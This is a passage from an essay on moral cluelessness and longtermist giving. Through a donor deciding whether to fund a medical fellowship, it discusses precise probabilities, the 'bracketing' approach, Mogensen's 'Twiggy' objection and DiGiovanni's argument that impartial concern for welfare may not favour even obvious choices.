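A defender of precise probabilities must reject the conceptual premise and accept that a particular number can be justified even when she can't say why it is better than nearby numbers. She also has a lot to estimate because, as DiGiovanni points out, a best guess about all the consequences should include far-fetched ones, such as how civilisations elsewhere in the universe might respond to ours. She can't ignore these just because they are strange, and they could change her verdict on the fellowship.

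### Setting aside what nobody can foresee

The donor could instead drop the normative premise and decide by the effects she understands, an approach called bracketing. One of the two essays that shared second prize defends a version that starts with individuals. The donor asks how her act affects each person, sets aside everyone for whom she is clueless about the effect, and considers the rest. A child who receives a vaccine this year clearly benefits, but the donor has no idea what the vaccine will do for any particular person in the year 3000.

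Mogensen doubts that the donor can divide people up so neatly. In Aldred and Tremlett's report, he suggests giving the name Twiggy to whoever would be in a certain position if the donor chose one of the options. The other option is then worse for Twiggy by definition, even though the donor has no idea who Twiggy is. DiGiovanni raises a related problem about people who would exist only if the donation had some disastrous effect in the far future. The donor isn't clueless about whether the donation harms them, so the harm to them still counts against it.

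Even if bracketing works, it supports only some investments in successors. It could support the fellowship because the fellowship's graduates will treat patients over the next few decades. The case for a fund meant to grow for five hundred years would be much weaker, since nearly all its intended benefits lie in the period the donor sets aside.

People who accept all three of DiGiovanni's premises can no longer believe that impartial concern for welfare favours even the choices that seem obvious. In Tremlett's thread, Vasco Grilo asked DiGiovanni to compare torturing one's family and friends with giving $100 to a charity that helps shrimp. DiGiovanni does not think the total consequences favour the donation. He agrees that, all things considered, it would be very hard to deny that people should prefer it. But the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a duty not to torture anyone, and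 the donor has no comparable duty to endow a fellowship.
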